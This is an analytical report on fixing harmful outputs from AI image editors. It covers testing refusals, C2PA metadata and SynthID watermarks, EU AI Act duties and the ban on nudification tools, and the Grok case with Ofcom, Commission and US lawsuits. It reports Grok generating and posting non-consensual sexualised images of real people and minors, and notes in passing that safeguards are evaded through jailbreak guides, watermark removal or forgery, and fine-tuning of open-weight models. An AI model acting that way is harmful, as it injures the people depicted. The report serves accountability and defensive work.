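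After any change, the provider should test both harmful and harmless requests. Suppose that before the change, the editor complied with 70% of requests for sexual edits and refused 1% of harmless portrait edits. If it now complies with 1% of the sexual requests and refuses 2% of the harmless ones, most people would call the fault repaired. If it refuses 40% of the harmless ones instead, the provider has removed much of the feature and still needs a more precise check.

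The provider should run the same tests on every mode, because the April figures show that a result from thinking mode is a poor guide to standard mode. Cattell and colleagues propose rerunning old samples on each new version. The provider would have to do this often, since Images 2.6 arrived eight weeks after the card for Images 2.5.

### Why no block reaches an open-weight copy

These checks work only where the provider controls the service. Stability AI sells access to its models and also releases some of them for download. It filters prompts and outputs in real time on its hosted service, so improving those filters has no effect on downloaded copies.

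A checker may block little even when the user chooses to run it. Cheng and colleagues switched on a separate checker when they tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an open-weight model, and it stopped only 3% of the harmful prompts. The checker compares each picture with a fixed list of unsafe concepts, mostly sexual, so it missed most other kinds of harm.

Changes to the model itself are included in the copies users download. Stability AI filters sexual material out of its training data and fine-tunes its models before release to make them less able to produce harmful pictures. But these measures help only with new releases, and users can train a downloaded model on new pictures to restore some of what the developer removed.

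A company that offers an open-weight model as a hosted service can add its own checks. If the office worker had made the picture with a copy of the model on his own computer, those checks would not stop him from making another.

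## Repair by marking where an image came from

A provider can't recall a forbidden picture once it has reached the user, but its image editing tool may already have marked the file as AI-made. The two main kinds of mark are signed metadata under the C2PA standard and an invisible watermark such as SynthID. Metadata is stored alongside the picture in the same file and can describe its origin in detail. A watermark is part of the picture itself, so it is harder to lose but carries less information.

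### Making and checking C2PA metadata

Suppose the office worker's editor follows the C2PA standard. After generating the picture of his colleague, it does four things:

1. It writes a record of origin, which can include the name of the tool, the time and the fact that AI made or altered the picture.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, which will match only an exact copy, and adds it to the record.
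3. It signs the record with a private key that only the provider holds, and adds a certificate that names the provider and contains the matching public key.
4. It stores the signed record in the image file.

Anyone who receives the file can check it with software that recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the record. The two will differ if someone has altered the picture. The software also checks that the certificate comes from a trusted issuer and uses the public key to test the signature, which will fail if someone has altered the record.

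A successful check shows who signed the record and that the picture has not changed since. It does not by itself show that AI made the picture, because camera manufacturers and news organisations are adopting the same standard for their own material, as OpenAI explains in its help pages. The reader has to open the record to find out whether AI made the picture.

The record is easy to lose. Social networks often convert an upload to a smaller file, and the new file lacks the record unless their software copies it across. If a network copies the record but compresses the picture, the hash no longer matches, so the network would have to sign a new record that refers to the old one. A screenshot also lacks the record, because it is a new file made from whatever is on the screen. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns of all these losses.

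### Embedding and detecting a watermark

SynthID changes an image's pixels in a way that people can't see but software can recognise. Watermarks of this kind generally use two neural networks that engineers train together. The first learns to add a faint pattern across the picture, and the second learns to detect it. Between the two steps, the engineers compress, crop and resize the training pictures, which favours patterns that survive such changes.

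The detector scores how closely a picture matches the watermark pattern and reports a watermark if the score reaches a threshold. A false positive is a report of a watermark in a picture that has none, which can make a real photograph look AI-made. A false negative is a failure to detect an embedded watermark.

As with the threshold for matching hashes, adjusting the detector to miss fewer watermarked pictures makes it wrongly flag more unmarked ones, and vice versa. In an invented example, the watermark consists of 48 ones and zeros, which the detector tries to read from every picture. Each digit matches by chance half the time in a picture without the watermark, and 80% of the time in a watermarked picture after heavy compression.

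| Matching digits required | Unmarked pictures wrongly flagged | Compressed watermarked pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 48 | About 1 in 600,000 | 64% |
| 36 of 48 | About 1 in 2,800 | 15% |

On a platform that receives 10 million unmarked pictures a day, the stricter threshold would wrongly flag about 17 of them and the looser one about 3,600. A company anxious not to call news photographs fake will choose the stricter threshold and miss more AI-made pictures. Real detectors are more sophisticated, but their makers face the same choice.

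### Which providers mark their images

OpenAI has added C2PA metadata to its images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it announced that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface would also carry SynthID, which can survive changes such as screenshots. Google, whose DeepMind division developed SynthID, also uses both marks. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that Google's Gemini uses C2PA metadata. Meta AI used a different metadata field.

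Microsoft, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, have since signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on marking, which normally calls for both signed metadata and a watermark. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the code's section for providers. Stability AI, SpaceXSI, Midjourney and Adobe were not among them.

A company that hasn't signed may still mark its images. Adobe was a founding member of the C2PA coalition, and Stability AI reported adding C2PA metadata, including the model's name and version, to images made through its developer interface. Membership of the coalition is also a poor guide to whether a company marks its images. Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee, yet in March 2026 Indicator found that images from meta.ai did not appear to carry C2PA metadata.

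### How likely an unmarked image is to be AI-made

An unmarked picture may still be AI-made, so a moderator who finds no mark can't conclude that the picture is real. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 pictures out of 100 are AI-made and that 60% of those keep a readable mark. A moderator can identify 18 pictures by their marks. Of the other 82, 70 are real and 12 are AI-made, so an unmarked picture has about a 15% chance of being AI-made.

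The missing mark lowers the moderator's estimate from 30% to about 15%, which is useful but far from proof. If 90% of AI-made pictures kept their marks, the estimate would fall to about 4%. The calculation also assumes that the detector never flags a real picture.

For a picture that already looks suspicious, 15% is probably too low, because people who want to deceive have a reason to choose a tool that adds no mark. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that OpenAI's marks do nothing about images from less scrupulous sources. OpenAI's public checker therefore gives no verdict when it finds neither mark.

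### Tests of whether platforms label marked images

Indicator ran its first audit of AI labels in autumn 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool.

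The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026), used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

At Instagram's rate, a missing label is very weak evidence that a picture is not AI-made. If the platform labelled only 14% of the AI-made pictures in the moderator's set, an unlabelled picture would still have about a 27% chance of being AI-made, barely below the initial 30%.

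The audits measured labels, which can be missing even if the file still has its mark. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. According to IPTC, Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI as AI-made, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they didn't check the metadata field that Meta used. Indicator also found that the result depended on the device it used for the upload.

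Both audits predate OpenAI's use of SynthID and the EU's marking requirement, so the rates may be higher now. A repeat audit should check each file before and after posting, to distinguish marks the platform removed from marks it kept but ignored.

### How well marks and detectors hold up

OpenAI acknowledges that compression, cropping, noise, edits and format conversion can degrade a watermark, but its help page gives no figures for how often watermarks survive. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately remove some watermarks and forge others on pictures that never had them. A watermark is therefore good evidence of origin for ordinary pictures, but weaker evidence when someone has the motive and skill to tamper with it.

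Tests of the detectors have been discouraging. Indicator ran 243 tests in summer 2026 for *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven of the providers it examined did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of those that did, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. The missed images might have lacked a mark, or the detectors might have failed to find it, and these failures need different repairs.

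More companies now offer a detector. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) reports that Meta and TikTok introduced theirs in recent months. But if a detector recognises only one company's marks, a fact-checker has to try several in turn.

A label also has to change what viewers believe, and Indicator's audits did not test that. Indicator warns that ordinary users struggle to interpret AI labels and that people dismiss real images as synthetic. Researchers could show people the fake photograph of the collapsed bridge, with and without a label, and ask whether they would still take the train. They should also include unlabelled real photographs, because people who get used to labels may trust any image without one. Until a platform has such results, it shouldn't assume that labelling the bridge picture has stopped travellers from changing their plans.

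### What a mark changes about where the case goes

The colleague does not know which editor made the picture, so she cannot report the fault to its provider. A mark could identify the editor. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* gives a sample result in which the checker finds C2PA metadata and returns the issuer ("OpenAI OpCo, LLC"), the model, and the time of generation to the second. A defect report needs all of these details.

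By the time she downloads the picture, the social network may have removed the metadata. The network's software is better placed to check because it receives the original upload. It could read the marks before converting the file, save the result and send it to her with the decision on her complaint. OpenAI offers its checker through a developer interface, so a network could automate the check.

She may be reluctant to upload the picture to yet another company. The EU code addresses this by requiring signatories to delete each picture as soon as they have checked it. They must also offer a signed copy of the result, with a hash of the picture and the time of the check. She could attach this copy to her first message to the provider as evidence of where the picture came from, and send the picture itself only if the provider's staff need it.

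A positive result from OpenAI's checker means that an OpenAI tool generated or exported the file. It does not identify the person who made the image, so the colleague would still need other evidence against the office worker. If someone made a picture with one company's generator and sharpened it with another's, the most recent mark might identify only the second company. A reporter who suspects this should write to both companies.

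The mark gives the platform a reason to add a label. A label helps most when a picture does harm by deceiving people, as with the candidate in handcuffs.

A label does not restore the colleague's privacy. The picture would still humiliate her even if everyone at her firm knew it was fake. The network should not close her complaint by labelling the post, and the provider should not treat better marking as a repair for an image editor that undresses people.

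### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate or alter images to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-made. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from launch. Older systems had until 2 December, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so their grace period has just ended.

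Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A separate EU ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent took effect the day the grace period ended.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), providers must mark images if their system has replaced a face, changed someone's body shape, or added or removed objects in a way that changes the meaning. Minor cropping, colour correction and noise reduction don't require a mark. By these standards, the colleague's picture and the images of the crushed door and the collapsed bridge all need marks.

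Apart from the provider's duty to mark images, Article 50 requires professional users to label deep fakes visibly. The guidelines exempt individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, even if they post the results on social media. The duty is therefore narrower than the EBU suggests when it writes that the EU now requires labels on all AI-generated or modified content. The office worker probably had no duty under the Act to label his picture, although the editor's provider had to mark it.

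The duty also doesn't cover platforms that only spread other people's pictures. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and help people detect AI-made content, but the AI Act doesn't require it. According to the guidelines, a label doesn't affect whether a picture is illegal, so a platform in the EU must assess the colleague's notice as it would a notice about an unlabelled post.

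### What the code of practice asks of providers

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) led the drafting of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission published on 10 June. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A provider that uses another method has to convince the national authorities that it works.

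For images, signatories normally have to use both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Their terms of use must ban tampering with the metadata. They must also offer a free detector, though smaller companies may charge heavy users. Journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers always get free, unlimited access to the detector.

The code requires metadata that records whether AI made or altered the picture and includes a time stamp if the system knows the time. It encourages providers to add the names of the company and the system, but does not require it. The signing certificate will usually identify the company anyway, but the model version may be missing.

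Signatories to the code must test whether their marks and detectors still work after an image is compressed, screenshotted, mirrored, cropped, rescaled, or printed and scanned. They must also assess deliberate removal and copying of the marks. The code calls for low error rates but sets no numerical limit, and companies will use their own benchmarks until common tests exist. Authorities can request the documentation, but the code gives the public no such right, so outsiders will find it hard to compare companies' watermarks.

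By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this with a shared detector, a common way of sending queries to each company's detector, or a public signal in the picture that shows which detector to use. With any of these, the colleague would not have to try one company's detector after another.

### Open-weight models and missing marks

In its report for April 2024 to April 2025, Stability AI said it had not added provenance data to images from its openly released models. It used C2PA only on its hosted service, and said that other kinds of watermark had reduced image quality. Newer releases may differ, so anyone relying on marks from a particular Stability AI model should check its current documentation and test a few new images.

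The AI Act has given the company little reason to change this. The guidelines apply Article 50 to complete AI systems, including open-source ones, but not to a model released on its own. Developers of such models are only encouraged to build in marking. A company that turns the model into a public image editor becomes the provider of a system and has to mark its output.

Some watermarking software runs as a separate step after the model generates an image, so a person with a downloaded copy of the model can skip it. Watermarking built into the model is included in every copy, although further training may weaken it. The code encourages model developers to use built-in watermarking, partly because it makes compliance easier for companies that build on their models.

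### When a marking failure is a defect

Unmarked pictures are a defect when the provider's system repeatedly produces them and the law or the provider's own rules require a mark. Other marking failures happen after the picture has left the editor, so someone else may need to make the repair.

| Failure | Defect in the provider's system? | Who should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh pictures from the editor have no mark | Yes, if it recurs and a mark is required | The provider |
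| A platform strips the metadata, but the watermark survives | No | The platform, which EU law encourages but doesn't oblige to act |
| Ordinary compression destroys the watermark | Yes, if it happens often | The provider, with the watermark's supplier |
| The platform keeps the mark but shows no label | No | The platform |
| The detector misses an intact mark | Yes | The provider, with the detector's supplier |
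| Somebody deliberately removes a mark | Perhaps, if removal is easy; the act itself can be a policy violation | The provider, for the weakness |
| A real photograph carries a forged mark | Yes, if others can repeat the forgery | The provider, with the supplier of the mark |

To find out where a mark disappeared, a reporter can generate several pictures, download them directly and check them before posting them. If the check finds no marks, the fault is in the editor or the detector. If it finds marks that are missing from the posted copies, the platform has removed or damaged them. The test works with any harmless subject, such as a teapot, so nobody has to make another sexual picture of a volunteer.

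One missing mark may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's help page mentions pictures that predate the marks, unsupported products and unsupported file types. A report should therefore include the date, the product and how the tester exported the file. An export option that never adds a mark is still worth reporting, since people who want unmarked pictures could choose it.

Forging a watermark can do more harm than losing one because it casts doubt on real evidence. Suppose a railway bridge collapses and someone adds a forged watermark to a witness's photograph of it. The detector would flag the picture as made or altered by AI, and a newsroom might reject it. The witness should keep the original file, particularly if the camera signed it under C2PA.

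The repair depends on what the forger exploited. A forger who steals a provider's signing key can produce metadata that passes every check, so the provider has to withdraw the certificate and replace the key. A forged watermark may require a new pattern or a better detector. If the forged watermark is SynthID on a supposed OpenAI image, OpenAI would probably need Google's help, but under the code a signatory remains responsible for marks that another company supplies. The witness should therefore report the false result to OpenAI first.

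The code requires signatories to monitor substantiated shortcomings that relevant third parties report and to take corrective action. Someone who reports a missing mark therefore has firmer grounds for demanding a repair than someone who reports a sexualised edit under the providers' published reporting policies. But the code sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the provider to let the reporter retest it.

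## When the law holds the provider responsible

A provider may decide that the tester's report describes no defect, but that decision doesn't bind a regulator or a court. Lawyers and engineers also use "defect" differently, so a failure in an image editor can be a defect in one sense but not the other.

| Meaning of "defect" | Who decides | What they look for | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
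| Engineering fault | The provider's staff | A forbidden picture that others can produce again | A repair and a retest |
| Breach of a safety duty | A regulator, whose decision the company can challenge in court | A risk the company failed to assess or reduce, or a system it offered without adequate safeguards | A fine or an order to change the service |
| Ground for compensation | A court | A product less safe than the law requires, which caused a kind of harm the law covers | Damages for the injured person |

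Suppose an image editor with good checks turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude once in 10,000 attempts. Its engineers have a fault to fix, but the provider may still have met its safety duties. The person in the picture will get no compensation from the provider unless a court finds that the product was unsafe and that her injury is of a kind the law compensates. The Grok case raises questions about the fault, the provider's duties and compensation.

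### From blaming users to changing Grok

In late December 2025, X let users ask Grok to edit pictures that other people had posted, without requiring the consent of the person pictured. Grok could publish the result in the same thread. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted an altered version that showed her in a revealing bikini.

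AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates platforms' algorithms, counted the pictures, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which also ran the election tests described earlier.

| | AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Material | About 20,000 images generated by Grok on X | A random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted |
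| Main result | 53% showed people in minimal clothing | About 65% were sexualised, or roughly 3 million when scaled up |
| Young people | 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger | An estimated 23,000 sexualised images appeared to show children |

Both counts include bikinis and underwear, so the totals are much larger than the number of nudes. Neither shows how many of the people pictured had consented. The estimate of 23,000 is based on about 100 sampled pictures, so the true figure could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000 even if the reviewers classified every picture correctly. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This wording treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that each picture meets the legal definition.

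The company first blamed users. On 3 January Elon Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", and X's safety account repeated the warning. These statements treated the pictures purely as policy violations. Four days later, Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still making sexualised images of famous women and minors.

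The restriction to paying subscribers on 9 January reduced the number of people who could make requests, but it didn't change what Grok would do for those who paid. The company changed Grok's behaviour only in mid-January, when it added technical measures against editing real people into revealing clothes.

The January measures addressed the fault in Grok but did not settle who was to blame, and xAI has kept to its earlier position in court. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the company sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case. In November, *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that xAI had denied responsibility in three US cases, arguing that users, not the company, had generated the images.

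### Whether the changes held

Reuters ran the best early test. In mid-January, its reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round at the end of the month. The drop is small enough to be due to chance.

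Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such pictures than before. The measures therefore seem to have worked much better in public threads than in private chats.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and a US politician on Grok's website in June. Some of the images may predate the repair, so they are better evidence of a failure to remove old images than of a failure to block new ones. Guides to getting around the limits were also circulating publicly, and Mindgard reported another weakness in July.

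### What Ofcom and the European Commission must prove

The UK regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January into the platform X over its duties under the Online Safety Act. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026), last updated on 14 October, lists the case as still open.

Ofcom can find X in breach for failing to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk from illegal content, or for failing to use proportionate measures to keep such content from users and remove it swiftly. It does not have to prove that a particular picture was illegal and stayed up. One fake nude on X would not prove either failure, but a platform that never assessed an obvious risk could be in breach even if moderators removed every picture within minutes.

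In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. It had found that accounts without age verification could reach some pornography on X under certain conditions. After X changed its age checks, Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children from harmful content, without making findings on them.

If the evidence indicates a breach, Ofcom will issue a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers or internet providers to withdraw from the service.

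The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act and had reached no decision by early December. The Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the systemic risks of their services every year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission therefore has to show that X's risk assessment or countermeasures were inadequate when X added Grok's functions. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

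Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could reply that Grok is a separate company's product, but Vergnolle concludes that it is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have assessed it either way.

She argues that these existing rules should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe would do better to enforce them vigorously than to add new ones. The argument is strong for Grok on X but much weaker for the colleague's case, because the risk duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and the editor that made the picture may be neither. The colleague's social network might have to assess the risk of such pictures spreading, but that would not require the editor's provider to refuse the request.

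### When a general image generator falls under the EU ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends Article 5 of the AI Act, fills part of this gap by banning "nudification" tools. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that make or alter realistic pictures of "an identifiable natural person’s intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

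A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose intended purpose is to make such pictures. For general image generators, everything depends on a second ground, which has two parts:

- The system's design or capabilities make the forbidden picture "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to reliably prevent such pictures and "to correct observed or reported misuse".

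A general image generator that meets both conditions is therefore illegal to offer in the EU, even if its maker never intended this use. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reads the ban the same way and adds that the ban then applies to the part of the system that generates the forbidden content.

According to the preamble, "adequate" safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Examples include refusal training, checks on requests and outputs, and abuse detection. A provider can therefore comply even if someone occasionally gets a forbidden picture, but it needs evidence that its safeguards work.

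The word "reproducible" is close to the engineering test for a defect, and the phrase "reported misuse" gives a defect report legal weight. A provider that receives proof of a repeatable failure and does nothing will find it hard to argue that it corrects reported misuse. A reporter should therefore keep proof of when the provider received the report and, if the pictures fall under Article 5, cite that article in the report.

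Many sexualised pictures do not qualify. The preamble excludes realistic, partially nude pictures that neither reveal intimate parts nor show sexual activity. The ban's reach over the report's cases, as the text stands, looks like this:

| System | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A website built to undress people in photographs | Yes, because that is its intended purpose |
| A general editor that repeatedly turns portraits into nudes and has no effective check | Yes, on the second ground |
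| The same editor with state-of-the-art checks and prompt repairs | Probably not, even if a few nudes get through |
| An editor that puts the colleague in her underwear but never exposes more | Probably not |
| An editor that fakes a candidate's arrest or a collapsed bridge | No |

So neither the US removal duty nor the EU ban is likely to cover the colleague's picture, although the provider's own rules forbid it. The ban also wouldn't cover many of the Grok pictures in the two counts. But it may apply to her editor if the editor also produces nudes when someone changes the wording slightly.

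The ban on use probably does not apply to the office worker because, like the EU labelling duty, it exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity. Any case against him would therefore depend on other law.

Under the preamble, which corrections are reasonable for an open-weight model depends partly on how the model was released. According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards from such a model becomes responsible for the modified version as a new system.

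### Enforcing the ban

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky explains that for small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures. An undressing site with an annual turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, which may not deter a profitable operator.

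National authorities, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency, enforce the ban together with the Commission's AI Office. According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems embedded in very large platforms, which should include Grok on X. People can complain to the competent authority or go directly to court. For cases within the AI Office's remit, they can complain through an online tool.

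On the first day, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to limit the spread of nudification apps. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported the next day that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but evidently not every site whose whole business is now illegal will leave voluntarily. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so how it interprets "adequate" could still change.

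### Whether a provider must report the failure to an authority

Correcting a fault and reporting it are separate duties. The preamble to the ban suggests that the safeguards of hosted systems' providers could include ways to track and report misuse, but the ban itself sets no deadline for reporting a failure to an authority.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. Serious incidents include serious harm to someone's health and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a fake nude might count.

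Article 73 applies only to "high-risk" systems. The term covers listed uses such as recruitment and border control, and a general image editor is not normally on the list. The list does include systems intended to influence elections, but an editor does not become such a system because one user fakes an image of an arrest. The amended Act has also postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027, so until then Article 73 has little practical effect even for systems on the list.

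Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A flood of pictures like Grok's more plausibly counts as a serious incident than the colleague's single picture. Even so, the duty may not cover an image editor that runs on a smaller, separate model.

US state law offers even less. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. These include stolen model files and loss of control that cause injury or death, and catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act targets similarly extreme harm, and neither law was written to address fake nudes or forged election scenes.

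Federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, but these reports cover the image and the user, and the service need not explain why a generator made the image. For most of the failures considered here, an authority will learn of the fault only if it asks, or if a victim, researcher or journalist reports it.

### What the new Product Liability Directive covers

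The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, lets injured people claim compensation for defective software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the previous rules, so an image editor's release date could decide which law applies.

A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use. The claimant does not have to be the company's customer or prove that it was careless. The colleague could therefore sue over an editor she had never used.

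Her harder task would be to show the right kind of damage. The directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

She might have a claim if the picture caused depression that a doctor diagnosed. Humiliation or loss of privacy alone would not be enough, because the directive's preamble excludes privacy infringements and purely financial losses as grounds for liability on their own. The directive would also not cover the candidate's lost votes or the insurer's payment for a door that was never damaged, so those claims would have to rely on another law.

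The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage. But if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm she suffered, the court must presume a defect unless the company disproves it. A victim of a realistic fake nude could argue that a breach of the new ban triggers this presumption. No court has had a chance to decide whether the ban is such a requirement.

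If the claimant proved that the editor was defective, the company could not reduce its liability merely because the office worker contributed to the harm. Under the directive, a company remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, though it may try to recover money from the third party.

The directive does not cover free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a commercial editor on an image model released this way can still be liable for defects in the editor, including those that came with the model.

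### The lawsuits against xAI

Several American plaintiffs have sued xAI, arguing that Grok is a defective product. The South Carolina woman, suing as Jane Doe, filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in a California federal court on 23 January and demanded a jury trial. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in New York, alleging that xAI is strictly liable for Grok's design. Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove that the design was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

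The alleged defect is largely a lack of safeguards. According to Vergnolle, the plaintiffs in one amended complaint allege that xAI failed to implement "industry-standard guardrails". Like an engineering report, this claim compares Grok with what a competent provider would have built. In New York, a plaintiff generally has to show that a safer design was feasible, and rivals' refusals of the same requests would be useful evidence.

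Federal evidence rules bar the plaintiffs from using the January repair to prove that the earlier design was defective, though they may use it to show that a safer design was feasible if xAI disputes that. A provider therefore has little reason to delay a repair for fear that plaintiffs will use it as evidence.

Some of the people suing could not have protected themselves through X's rules. KQED describes an Ohio plaintiff who found at least six altered images of herself and reported them to X. Another plaintiff, who is not alleged to be an X user, alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a minor, which nobody shared on X, so asking X to remove them would have achieved nothing.

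Other cases extend the argument to different defendants and countries. An amended class action over child sexual abuse material now names Stability AI as well as xAI, according to *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026), published by the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser. In Britain, the Labour MP Jess Asato has brought a High Court claim that tests whether a developer is liable for sexualised images its users generate (Stanciuc, 2026, *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*). Clubic reports that SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing. That figure shows how seriously the company's accountants take the claims, but it is not an admission that they are sound.

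The reported rulings are procedural, and neither decides whether Grok was defective. On 30 July a California judge let women suing over Grok deepfakes keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). A California judge also declined to pause the women's proposed class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

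Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI is asking a Texas court to let it proceed with its suit against St. Clair for suing in New York instead. A person who never used X has a good argument that she never accepted those terms.

The plaintiffs' main legal obstacle may be Section 230, which protects a company only where someone else provided the content. xAI can point out that users chose the photographs and wrote the requests, while the plaintiffs can answer that Grok produced the pictures and, in many cases, posted them itself. If the courts agree with the plaintiffs, they will still have to decide whether Grok's design was defective and whether that defect, together with the user's request, caused the harm.
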